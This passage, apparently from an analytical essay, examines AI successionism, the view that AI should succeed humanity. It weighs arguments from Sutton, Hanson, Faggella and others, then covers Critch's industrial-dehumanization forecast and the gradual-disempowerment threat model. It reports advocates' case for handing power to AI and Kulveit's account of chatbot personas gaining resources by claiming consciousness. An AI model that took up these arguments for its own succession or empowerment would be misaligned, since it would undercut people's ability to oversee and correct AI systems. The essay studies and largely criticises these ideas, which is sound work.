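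Samuel lists several admirers of e/acc, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named its thinkers among his "patron saints". Such admiration is limited evidence of support for successionism. Much of e/acc's founding text is an argument for free markets and against central control of technology, which many people accept without wanting AI to replace anyone.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is among the most eminent scientists to welcome succession. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

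### Could AI have more value than we do?

Faggella's image of the torch contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe matters because of something that minds have, such as conscious experience, and not because of any particular species.
2. This thing can exist in greater amounts, or in higher forms, than humans are capable of.
3. AI could have far more of it and carry it to places where humans cannot live.
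4. We should prefer a future with much more value to one with less, even if we have no part in it.

If humans and the best possible AI cannot both have the future, it follows that AI should have it.

Many people already accept something like the claim about species. If wise and happy aliens landed on Earth, few of us would think their lives didn't matter. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced the best possible minds in one species of ape.

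Samuel replies that nothing has value from a cosmic point of view, because "it's always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to the universe's point of view. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI could have a great deal of value, since a happy AI's life would presumably be valuable to the AI. The reply works best against the claim that we should prefer the richer future even if we are absent from it, because the people who give up their place lose everything, while the machines that gain do not exist yet and would not miss lives they never had. But a successionist could respond that future human generations do not exist yet either, and most people think we should care about them.

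Laine has a different objection, about the "something" that is supposed to come in greater amounts. Suppose someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones. You object that real trees grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. The "forest successionist" answers that advanced technology can supply more of every property on your list, and that you are being sentimental. Laine thinks this answer makes the same mistake as wanting to maximise happiness or intelligence. Nobody can list everything that is good about a forest, let alone about love, so increasing the listed properties may destroy whatever the list left out.

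He gives examples from conversations with people in technology, some of whom tell him that complexity is what ultimately matters. But on one standard mathematical measure, complexity is greatest when everything is random. Entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is greatest in a universe at absolute zero where nothing moves. Faggella has coined his own word, "potentia", for what matters, and Laine suspects that it escapes these absurd results only because it is so hard to define.

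In one of the good rejoinders under Laine's essay, a reader agrees that plastic trees would be worse but asks how hard Laine tried to imagine a forest that really was better. Loggers have cut 96% of the old redwoods on the American West Coast, and a fungus has all but wiped out the American chestnut, so today's forests are far from perfect. The reader describes a superforest with trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, fireflies, walkways among the branches and no ticks. People could prefer this forest without maximising a formula, just as someone who had known a compassionate and poetic AI for years might prefer it to any child they could have.

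That shows that the case for succession does not have to rest on a crude definition of value. But the reader also says the superforest should not replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Replacing humanity would be like replacing every forest.

Another commenter thinks Laine has misread Faggella. The commenter takes "potentia" to mean something like life growing more complex while respecting individuals, rather than a quantity to increase, and thinks the Worthy Successor project is meant to question whether humans must be in charge, without presuming that AI will replace them. This position is attractive, but it is much milder than the one Faggella's audience applauded in New York.

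Another problem with the argument from value is that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligence that feels nothing, arguing that such minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they give no evidence for it. Bostrom's dystopia of unconscious digital minds relies on the opposite possibility, that competition favours minds without experience. If it does, the AI systems that replace humanity could lack consciousness altogether.

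### Are AI systems our descendants?

In July 2026 the economist Robin Hanson published *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, which defends AI on the grounds that it is our kin. His argument does not require AI minds to be better than ours.

Hanson thinks evolved creatures are generally wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He considers future AI systems our descendants, so he thinks we should expect to treat them as parents treat children.

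Critics told Hanson that calling AIs our descendants was a metaphor, because AI has no human DNA, but he insists that he means it literally. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendency to cause more of the same. Genes are only one way to pass on that tendency. For hundreds of thousands of years, human evolution has depended mostly on culture, which people pass on without changing anyone's DNA. By this definition, if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, their movement is your descendant, though friction soon stops it. A computer virus that could alter its own copies might last longer.

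Hanson adds criteria for which descendants most deserve indulgence, since nobody owes much to descendants like rolling pebbles. He favors those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AI does well by these standards because it is absorbing almost everything in our culture that it can. He had already written in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that we must free "our artificial descendants" to choose what they will become.

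Several of Hanson's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that using the word more broadly does not change how people feel. Instinct and tradition lead people to care about human children, but have not led anyone to care about artificial ones. Another reader doubted that people value descendants as such, arguing that they love particular people, or humanity for the traits that humans share. A theory of selection may identify our descendants, but these readers seem right that such a definition cannot settle the moral question of which ones we should step aside for.

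Hanson's criteria also count against the more drastic forms of succession, because human children are our descendants too, and an AI civilisation that crowded them out would harm them greatly. His distinction between descendants and rivals raises a similar problem. He can treat future AI as a descendant rather than a rival partly because it does not exist yet. Once it does, it will live alongside people and may compete with them for land and energy, and wariness is then the evolved response he describes.

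Sutton takes a looser view of kinship. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "our choice" whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel answered that kinship would not make everyone comfortable. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He suggested that we treat AI as sensible parents treat their children, making sure that they are honest and refuse to do harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that we can all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that people can still give their children a good education.

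One commenter on Laine's essay defends succession on the grounds that they feel no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI, and expect neither to share their values especially closely. When another reader asked whether they would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, the commenter replied that they had no plans for children and would rather work on robots, but added that existing robots are probably not conscious. The position is consistent, but succession might happen much sooner than 10,000 years from now, and most people feel much more strongly about their own grandchildren than about such distant descendants.

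### Is loyalty to humans a prejudice?

The word "speciesist", which Page used as an insult against Musk, also summarizes a serious argument. Racism and sexism are wrong because they discount people's interests for reasons unrelated to how much those people can suffer or feel pleasure. A mind's species and the material it runs on are also unrelated to that capacity. So if some AI systems have interests as strong as ours, counting those interests for less is a prejudice. Jezos and bayeslord expect future generations to look back on human-centred views of intelligence as we look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

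Laine accepts part of this. He counts women's rights, racial equality, gay rights and animal welfare among civilisation's great achievements, and each required people to care about others they had been ignoring. He also thinks we might commit tragedies by mistreating conscious machines.

But even if the argument succeeds, it supports only equal consideration, which humans would also receive. None of the earlier movements asked the people who already had rights to disappear. To get from equality to replacement, a successionist must add that AI would have more value than humans, and that claim faces the same difficulties as the torch argument.

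Opponents of succession also defend some partiality towards one's own kind. Laine, who praises the moral clarity of the writer Nina Panickssery's online arguments against succession, calls his version "a certain territoriality". He holds that people may protect themselves, keep their share of the universe and have their own goals without first proving that those goals are the best possible. Most people would not call a mother a bigot for saving her own son from a river before a stranger's son, but they would condemn her if she let the other boy drown to keep her son's shoes dry. By the same standard, partiality could justify humans in keeping what they need to live and govern themselves, but not in treating conscious machines cruelly.

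The reader who imagined the superforest can reply that if everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, so may the founders and employees of AI companies, who will carry on building. The AI systems may then be territorial too, and claim everything within reach. Succession would still happen, and nobody who believes in territoriality would have grounds to complain. A rule against aggression might not prevent this, since people can gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights.

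Laine's principle includes a right to resist, so its followers would have some grounds to complain. But permission to defend yourself doesn't guarantee that you will succeed. The argument from partiality shows that humans would wrong nobody merely by declining to be replaced. Whether they can avoid replacement depends on institutions and on who has power.

Another commenter asks what would follow if human control caused AI systems enormous suffering. This possibility is a strong reason not to treat human control as sacred, but a weaker reason to replace humans, because people could instead treat AI systems better or not create ones that suffer.

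### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton told Patel that succession is coming whether we like it or not, and gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
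4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel agreed with all of it. But the conclusion is broader than it may sound, because Sutton counts humans augmented with AI as possible successors, and succession by augmented humans might leave every family line intact.

The claim about intelligence and power is perhaps the easiest to doubt. Among humans, the cleverest people seldom rule, and Sutton himself remarks that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs. De Garis gives a more convincing reason to expect such machines, which is that the economic and military pressure to build them will be enormous. He weakens this argument by predicting a market of hundreds of trillions of dollars a year within 10 to 20 years, which is more than the world economy produces. Even so, he calls the rise of artilects only "probably" inevitable. The lack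 of a world government also does not prove that nobody can slow their development, since rival states have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous weapons.

Even if Sutton is right that some form of succession will happen, it does not follow that it will be good. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quotes Sutton and another leading AI scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber, and complains that many such thinkers confuse evolution with progress. A reader of the e/acc notes made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body return to the ecosystem.

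Jezos and bayeslord respond that if every species in our evolutionary tree had feared the branches that grew from it, our civilisation would never have emerged. This is true, and we are glad that it did emerge. But we are the branch that survived, and our being glad is not evidence that the species that died out had reason to welcome us.

Hendrycks also argues that even people who want AI to fill the cosmos have little reason to hurry. Each year of delay would deprive their future civilisation of a few galaxies at most, while rushing could produce the wrong civilisation.

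Part of Sutton's reply to such worries is that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him open to change. He also thinks humans should not feel entitled to have everything their way because they were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future should develop as one wants, since people want different things and will fight over them. Patel compared this to Russia before the revolution, when someone could agree that the tsar was governing badly and still want to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

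### Consent, and the step from possible to likely

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If nobody can prevent succession, people who don't want it cannot refuse it, and nobody has asked them. The biologist at Faggella's symposium expected only a select group to survive the merger with AI, and the others would presumably object.

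A successionist might reply that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, and that no generation gets to approve its heirs. But people who disliked factories were able to campaign for factory laws, whereas extinction or a permanent loss of power would leave nobody able to campaign.

Consent also matters to the story about the beloved AI. The commenter who tells it imagines someone deciding, after years of acquaintance, that an AI should continue as their descendant in place of a child. The argument is that if you are confident you will correctly believe this in fifty years, without having been tricked or addicted, you have reason to believe it now. One answer is that nobody can rule out tricks and addiction in advance. Another is that the person in the story gives up only their own line of descent, while the neighbours can still have children.

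The same commenter concludes that it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession today. This seems fair. Even a firm opponent might concede that some form of succession could be good if it took place over a million years, with everyone's agreement and with successors we understood well. But the commenter also says that many versions would be obviously bad, and that we should think very carefully before doing anything irreversible. Those who want to accelerate need the much stronger claim that the succession we are likely to get soon would be one of the good ones.

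Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing decisions to AI that is more careful on this point. It argues that AI systems are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions, but it recommends handing over to AI that reflects on moral arguments and sometimes changes its priorities in response. It prefers this to the haphazard mix of humans and AI that would otherwise emerge.

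Faggella requires the successor to be "worthy". If he means this strictly, he has as much reason as anyone to oppose a race that produces an unworthy one. But competition between companies and states would tend to favour machines that are capable, intelligent and able to survive. It would not obviously favour moral value, which is also the only part of his definition that nobody knows how to measure.

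### How many people accept replacement?

Good figures on this are lacking. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask how likely a disaster is, not whether the respondent would object to one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes a survey in which researchers who publish on machine learning divided 100% of probability among five outcomes of advanced AI. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%. A later survey reached about 2,700 researchers who had published at six leading conferences. Most of them put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5% or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024).

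Neither number measures support for succession, and the AI Impacts wording makes such support hard to express. A researcher who expected conscious AI to replace us, and looked forward to it, would not know which answer to choose.

Samuel writes that most people are "definitely not okay with it" but cites no poll. That is very probably right, though answers might depend on whether people were asked about extinction, a merger with machines, or a gradual handover over many generations.

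## Successionism as a source of risk

Successionism could be dangerous even if very few people want AI to replace humanity, because those few might build AI. Writers on AI risk have only recently treated it as a risk. In 2021 it appeared in the literature as a reason for not worrying about AI, and by 2026 it also appeared as an example of how humanity could lose control of its future.

A belief does harm only through what people do about it, so successionism is closer to a risk factor than to a risk in itself. A risk factor makes a harm more likely, as high blood pressure does for stroke. To show that successionism is a risk factor, someone would have to show that disaster is more likely with successionists than in an otherwise similar world without them.

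### One objection among many

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the reasons people give for dismissing the dangers of AI into six groups. The ethical objections include "Let the Smarter Beings Win," the hope that a superintelligence would be kind, and the suggestion that we should gamble on getting a good one.

Most of the other objections are factual, such as that dangerous AI is centuries away or that someone could always switch it off. Someone who wants the smarter beings to win, by contrast, accepts that AI could end humanity and thinks this would be good overall. Yampolskiy's main remedy for scepticism is education, since he finds it hard to see how a sharp mind could study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. That remedy seems unlikely to work on sceptics who already accept the danger.

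Yampolskiy comes close to treating successionism as a hazard. He warns that most AI researchers don't realise that successionists exist, and that some of them, such as de Garis, are AI researchers too. Elsewhere he calls the deliberate design of malevolent AI the strongest argument against sceptics, because nothing could be done about someone who set out to build it. He doesn't connect the two points by asking what a researcher who wanted humanity to lose might build.

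The older classification is still in use. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning and identifies several disagreements, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. Four speakers argue that machines can carry Earth-born life and the human legacy beyond the planet. An advantage of this approach is that a list of disagreements can include successionism without taking sides, which is much harder to do in a list of dangers.

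### Critch and industrial dehumanization

Critch, a mathematician by training who works part-time at an AI safety centre at UC Berkeley, named successionism and described it as a cause of human extinction in his essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He estimates an 85% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by about 2050. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to humans losing control of one of the first few systems with general intelligence, and the other 50 to "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of such systems and then gradually cede the Earth to them.

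Companies first automate the industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Eventually these industries can together sustain an economy that needs no humans as workers or customers, which Critch calls the machine economy. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, and it declines as the machine economy grows. Eventually pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills everyone. Critch expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

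People would presumably try to stop this, but Critch estimates that between 1% and 10% of humans would tolerate it. He expects this minority to die in the end too. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. Many of the hundreds of colleagues he has talked to told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

He describes six attitudes that can lead to successionism. Four involve a positive reason to accept the end of humanity: hatred of it, devotion to a transhumanist future, love for an AI partner, or a feeling that AI systems are our children. The other two are egoism, which means putting one's own goals or one's tribe's first, and shortsightedness, which he compares to that of oil executives who ignore global warming. An egoist need not have any opinion on whether AI *should* succeed humanity.

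Critch argues that people with different attitudes can work together without saying which attitude they hold. This makes his forecast more plausible but his category vaguer. If a greedy executive counts as a successionist, much of the danger comes from reckless competition, which lists of AI risks already include.

One commenter on the essay doubted that the slow process would ever matter, because technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans could probably kill everyone much faster. Critch replied that if humans lose control of an AI system and dehumanization follows, his probability estimates count the deaths under loss of control. He attributes extinction to successionism only if humanity dies out without such a loss of control.

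This avoids counting the same deaths twice, but it also attributes more of the total risk to successionism than to rogue AI, and the argument for that is weak. Critch does not estimate how likely industrial dehumanization would be if nobody were a successionist. If competition between companies would produce it anyway, successionism adds little to the 50%.

Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it. Critch could answer that the balance of power will change as the machine economy grows. But a confused majority might let the process continue even without a minority willing to accept extinction, in which case successionist beliefs would hardly be needed for extinction to happen.

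Critch's remedies mostly address the economy too. He wants humanity to act like a special-interest group, with strong businesses that care for people and lobby for them, and laws that require human involvement in industry. His only proposal aimed directly at the attitude is to build social movements that celebrate humanity. He has co-founded a healthcare start-up, so he is acting on his theory but also has a commercial interest in it.

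### Why the belief might spread

Critch describes who holds the attitude but says less about why it would become more common. A year later, Kulveit offered an explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Kulveit treats ideas as competing and evolving, and asks which will spread whether or not they are true.

The explanation starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. Some ideas reduce errors by predicting well, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. But errors also arise when two of a person's models of the world contradict each other, which people feel as the discomfort called cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the contradiction brings relief, so it can spread even if it is false.

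Kulveit describes five sources of this tension around AI:

- People who build AI want to see themselves as good, but most of them know the arguments that their work could be disastrous.
- Better AI threatens to make human skill and achievement obsolete, which is sad even if nobody dies.
- The thought of a future with no value in it is dreadful, so people look for ways to play it down or see it differently.
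- People want to be on the winning side of history, which makes them inclined to embrace whatever seems inevitable.
- Centuries of experience suggest that technology improves life, and warnings about AI contradict this.

He expects the tension to be greatest among people socially close to AI development, and to grow as general intelligence gets nearer. People then combine old ideas in new ways, and most of the combinations don't spread. The ones that do let someone believe that building AI is heroic, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

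The ideas available for this purpose fall into four groups. The first devalues humanity, so that its loss matters less. Kulveit quotes a tweet in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a dumb ending for life on Earth. Guilt about the environment and animals can also grow into a feeling that our replacement would be fair. This devaluation precedes what AI does to people and makes them readier to accept it, although people usually fear devaluation as a result of AI.

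A second group of ideas raises the standing of the successor. It includes the charge that favoring humans is speciesist, claims that AI is conscious, and the image of AI as our children, which Kulveit illustrates with quotes from Moravec and Sutton. He also includes confusion about ethics, which lets impressive-sounding arguments pass for good ones, and gives the physics in e/acc's founding text as an example.

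The third group presents succession as destiny. Kulveit's example is *The future of AI is already written*, in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that our only choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it.

The last group celebrates strength and speed, echoing Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. Kulveit's example is a manifesto by Andreessen that adapts lines from the Futurist Filippo Marinetti. It fits poorly, because Andreessen insists in the quoted passage that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is nearly the opposite of successionism.

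### AI systems as carriers

Kulveit's essay also describes how AI systems could help sustain such an ideology. The characters that chatbots adopt can express beliefs, spread them and, to some extent, act on them.

Two pressures affect which AI characters survive. Where nobody moderates them, the successful ones get people to give them time and resources, often by claiming to be conscious or by forming emotional bonds. These characters tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI and to offer grand theories of history. Developers, by contrast, want products that seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit places typical assistants of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, between these extremes because they accepted that succession was possible in theory but emphasised protecting humans.

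He concludes that AI systems mostly spread a mild version of the belief, consisting of talk about "cosmic evolution" and the moral importance of AI, and he admits the overall effect is unclear. This may be the easiest part of his account to check, because researchers could record what chatbots tell people about the future of humanity and then see whether those people's opinions changed.

### Does the explanation explain too much?

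The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that Kulveit psychologises his opponents. He wanted three separate pieces: a neutral one about how large systems of ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and one applying the theory to successionism. He also suggested that the essay could itself be a new weapon that the AI safety movement had developed against a rival.

Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom and had made notes for an essay on it, but that others had already written well about the subject for the same readers. In his experience, people who are given the theory without an example can't see its point, and any example will be somewhat controversial. He accepted that he should have used several examples.

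Other readers easily applied the same theory to AI safety, as Ngo had suggested one could. One wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might be the comfortable belief, because further bad news hardly hurts and nobody in particular is to blame for failing to save the world. Another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they have a secret insight of enormous importance. If the theory can explain both why one anxious engineer welcomes succession and why another dreads it, we can't use it to predict which reaction to expect.

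Kulveit partly concedes this, since he lists other beliefs that would relieve the same tension. An engineer can decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for good people to build the technology first. Kulveit calls successionism a less common result, but he doesn't explain why someone would choose it over the other beliefs.

Another objection was that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring would discredit nearly all beliefs, including true ones. Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread this way. People stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. He singles out successionism because it doesn't help people predict or coordinate anything, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses. He argues that because ethics is so hard, a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. This is a good reason to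 be suspicious of arguments for successionism, but it doesn't refute them. At least one philosopher, Derek Shiller, has argued for engineering our own extinction, and his argument needs an answer even if few philosophers agree with it.

One reader complained that words like "memetics" lend authority to the old accusation that one's enemies believe whatever suits them, without any work that could prove it wrong. That seems right about the essay as it stands, but the theory does have testable consequences. Successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among outsiders who know as much about AI, and people should become more sympathetic to it after they join. It should also appeal most to people distressed by AI progress. Another commenter expected this last prediction to fail, because successionists mostly assume that progress is good and never feel the fear or sadness that the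 belief is supposed to relieve.

Barnett's history shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether someone's career has shaped their views. In 2023 he described a future in which people hand their work and then their power to AI systems, whose values slowly drift until humans are powerless or extinct. He thought this somewhat likely and very bad. By 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and was arguing that full automation was inevitable and desirable. To one critic, this looked like a clever person rationalizing his career. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than it seemed and that he had worded the earlier comment badly. He still opposes a violent takeover, but thinks it would be good if AI systems gained legal rights and people hired them to run society. Another participant in the discussion believed the founders had held similar views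 well before they started the company, in which case their work there cannot have produced those views.

### Cause or symptom

Laine explains the belief differently. He attributes it partly to the culture of San Francisco, where people see human misery and sleek machines on the same streets, and to a wider habit of trusting impersonal procedures over anyone's judgement. He thinks the deepest source is an almost religious love of mathematics, common among scientists, that makes ordinary human life seem messy by comparison. He says successionists still seem few but their influence appears to be growing. Like Kulveit, he offers no measurements.

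A comment on the essay *Varieties of Doom* gives a more economic explanation. It argues that respect for ordinary people grew when they became valuable as workers and soldiers, and that full automation is reversing those incentives. It predicts that elites will therefore come to think less of humanity, regardless of what anyone writes online. If this is right, successionism is mainly a symptom, and arguing people out of it would do little good while the incentives remain.

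Successionism could worsen the loss of human power to AI even if it is only a symptom of that loss. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* takes its title from the Xhosa of southern Africa, many of whom killed their cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy, causing a famine. The essay says they would have voted to do it. It predicts that losing power to AI will probably feel fine, because people will develop a culture that explains why it is right. A belief that arrived this late could not have started the loss of power, but it could win over the last people willing to reverse it.

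### What evidence would show an effect

Successionist motives are hard to distinguish from commercial ones because both give a company reason to build powerful AI quickly, so speed alone is not evidence of successionism. A decision that the usual incentives don't explain would be better evidence, such as a laboratory giving up revenue to make its systems harder for humans to overrule. Internal records showing that succession was a reason for skipping a safety measure would be stronger still. Researchers could also survey staff about their views before they join and again some years later, then compare the choices of believers and non-believers who faced the same competition.

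Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. Critch's estimate and Samuel's account of Faggella's symposium show that some people in the industry accept replacement, but neither connects the belief to a decision.

Barnett, who started an AI company, has written that he hopes his work will help bring about the peaceful transfer of power to AI. This is direct evidence that such a transfer is among his aims. But he justifies developing AI quickly by the billions of lives that medical breakthroughs could save and by faster economic growth, and he might have founded the same company for those reasons alone. Perhaps his successionism mattered mostly because it removed a reason to stop.

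The clearest case of such beliefs affecting a laboratory is the founding of OpenAI, which Musk, who opposed succession, attributes to Page's indifference to human extinction. *Talking publicly about AI risk* suggests that Musk's concern for safety, by leading to OpenAI, probably did more to advance general AI than all the accelerationist advocacy up to that point. If so, ideas about succession influence laboratories, but not always in the direction their supporters would expect. Anyone who lists successionism as a risk factor because it could speed up AI would also have to consider listing the fear of AI.

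### Giving up the power to set goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* includes successionism among the risks without needing a theory of how it spreads. The paper defines control as setting and achieving goals, and divides it into four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which a heater lacks if it is too weak for a blizzard. The people and systems they rely on must have goals that fit their own.

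The paper then examines how AI could undermine each requirement for individuals, for organised groups and for humanity as a whole. Successionism is its main example of how AI could undermine goal-setting by humanity as a whole. The only other example is Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that would worship an AI god. The paper claims only that an ideology of giving up our goal-setting to AI might soon gain ground, not that humanity has adopted either idea.

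Humanity has no central authority or official purpose, so the paper describes humanity's goals as emerging from culture, markets and competition between ideas. This makes the entry on successionism slightly puzzling, because if successionism won over most people in a fair debate, humanity would have set itself a goal in the usual way. The paper also says explicitly that humanity can be in control without having good goals.

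The loss would come afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport stays in control by changing the route or booking a later flight. People who had permanently handed their decisions to AI could not change course if they regretted it. Under this framework, we can therefore object to an irreversible handover without deciding whether AI would govern well or whether its experiences matter more than ours. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that listing successionism as a risk is merely taking sides.

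Treating successionism as a source of risk works much better for control successionism than for experiential successionism. Someone who thinks that a world of AI minds could be better than ours, but wants humans to decide whether to create it, does not ask anyone to give up setting goals. The framework gives no reason to object to that position unless humans go on to choose their own extinction. The entry also identifies another way of losing control, which most lists already include, rather than a new kind of harm.

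The paper proposes that humanity change its goals gradually, with enough time to check that the new ones benefit people. It cites the United Nations' development goals and climate treaties as signs that suitable institutions already exist, and suggests that their slowness may be an advantage. Gradual change might protect a public that was being persuaded to accept succession, but it would do less about Critch's minority, who could keep building the machine economy without persuading anyone else.

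## The "gradual disempowerment" paper of 2025

Critch expects humanity to die out partly because a minority will tolerate it. Kulveit and colleagues, who released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, think humans could permanently lose power even if nobody wanted that to happen. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the version they published that July at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that small, steady improvements in AI could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

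The scenario does not need AI systems that plot against people. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what its developers or users want, and much of the work on AI risk asks what happens when alignment fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society even if each system did roughly what its owner wanted. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
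2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
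6. Humans could therefore lose their influence for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. It is easy to overlook how much institutions need people, because no society has ever managed without them.

### Why institutions have needed people

Someone who wants better hospitals can vote for a party that promises them. But even a government that ignored its voters would have a selfish reason to build hospitals, since sick people cannot work, pay taxes or fight.

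In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) supports this idea with a historical argument. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened factories and the elites' own safety, and that they had a strong interest in public education and healthcare because they needed skilled workers. This explanation must be incomplete, since many people campaigned for the vote because they thought it was right. But it would explain why reforms lasted even under governments that had little sympathy for them.

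In the economy, companies pay people to work and make what those people want to buy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and therefore their importance as customers.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. It has needed them to spread its ideas and to give it their attention, because songs nobody sings and stories nobody reads disappear. AI systems could both create culture and be its audience.

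States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and replacing them with machines would remove that worry. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues on local governments in China, which responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology and quelled it. This is some of the only direct evidence in the debate, but it concerns much weaker technology, and it shows a state getting better at controlling its people while still needing them.

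### Why the damage is hard to repair

People can normally use one institution to correct another. They can vote for regulation when companies treat them badly, or turn to newspapers and protests when the government fails them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these remedies at once, because wealth buys influence over laws, laws affect who becomes wealthy, and culture shapes what people demand of companies and governments.

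*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one such loop inside government. Selective outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at governing, which makes them less able to challenge what the AI decides. In the end they can still vote, but their votes no longer affect much. The loop requires no malice, but each step has to lead to the next. A scandal over a bad automated decision might just as easily persuade officials to take their powers back.

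Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection to the whole scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* He complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating disasters, include only feedback that makes things worse, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Borrowing a metaphor from a history of military technology, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

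Jedlička also thinks that people's expectations of AI matter as much as the technology itself. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might organise long before it could. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", meaning a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating very advanced AI.

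This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would lose power quietly. But a major social conflict could be a disaster too. Resistance also works best when the people resisting have something their opponents need, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that humans will have less and less of it.

Kulveit and colleagues call this scenario existential even if nobody dies because, like Bostrom and Ord, they count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. People who can't influence what happens can't build a better future or correct a bad one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the requirement of permanence explicit by counting surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It adds that individual decisions to delegate could all be reasonable, yet together weaken the institutions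 people would need to reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might well die in the end, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources and powerless people may be unable to keep them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He considers disempowerment the default outcome even if AI obeys its users, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. Under a repost of his essay, one commenter called disempowerment a real problem but not really an existential threat by itself.

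### A government that no longer lives off wages

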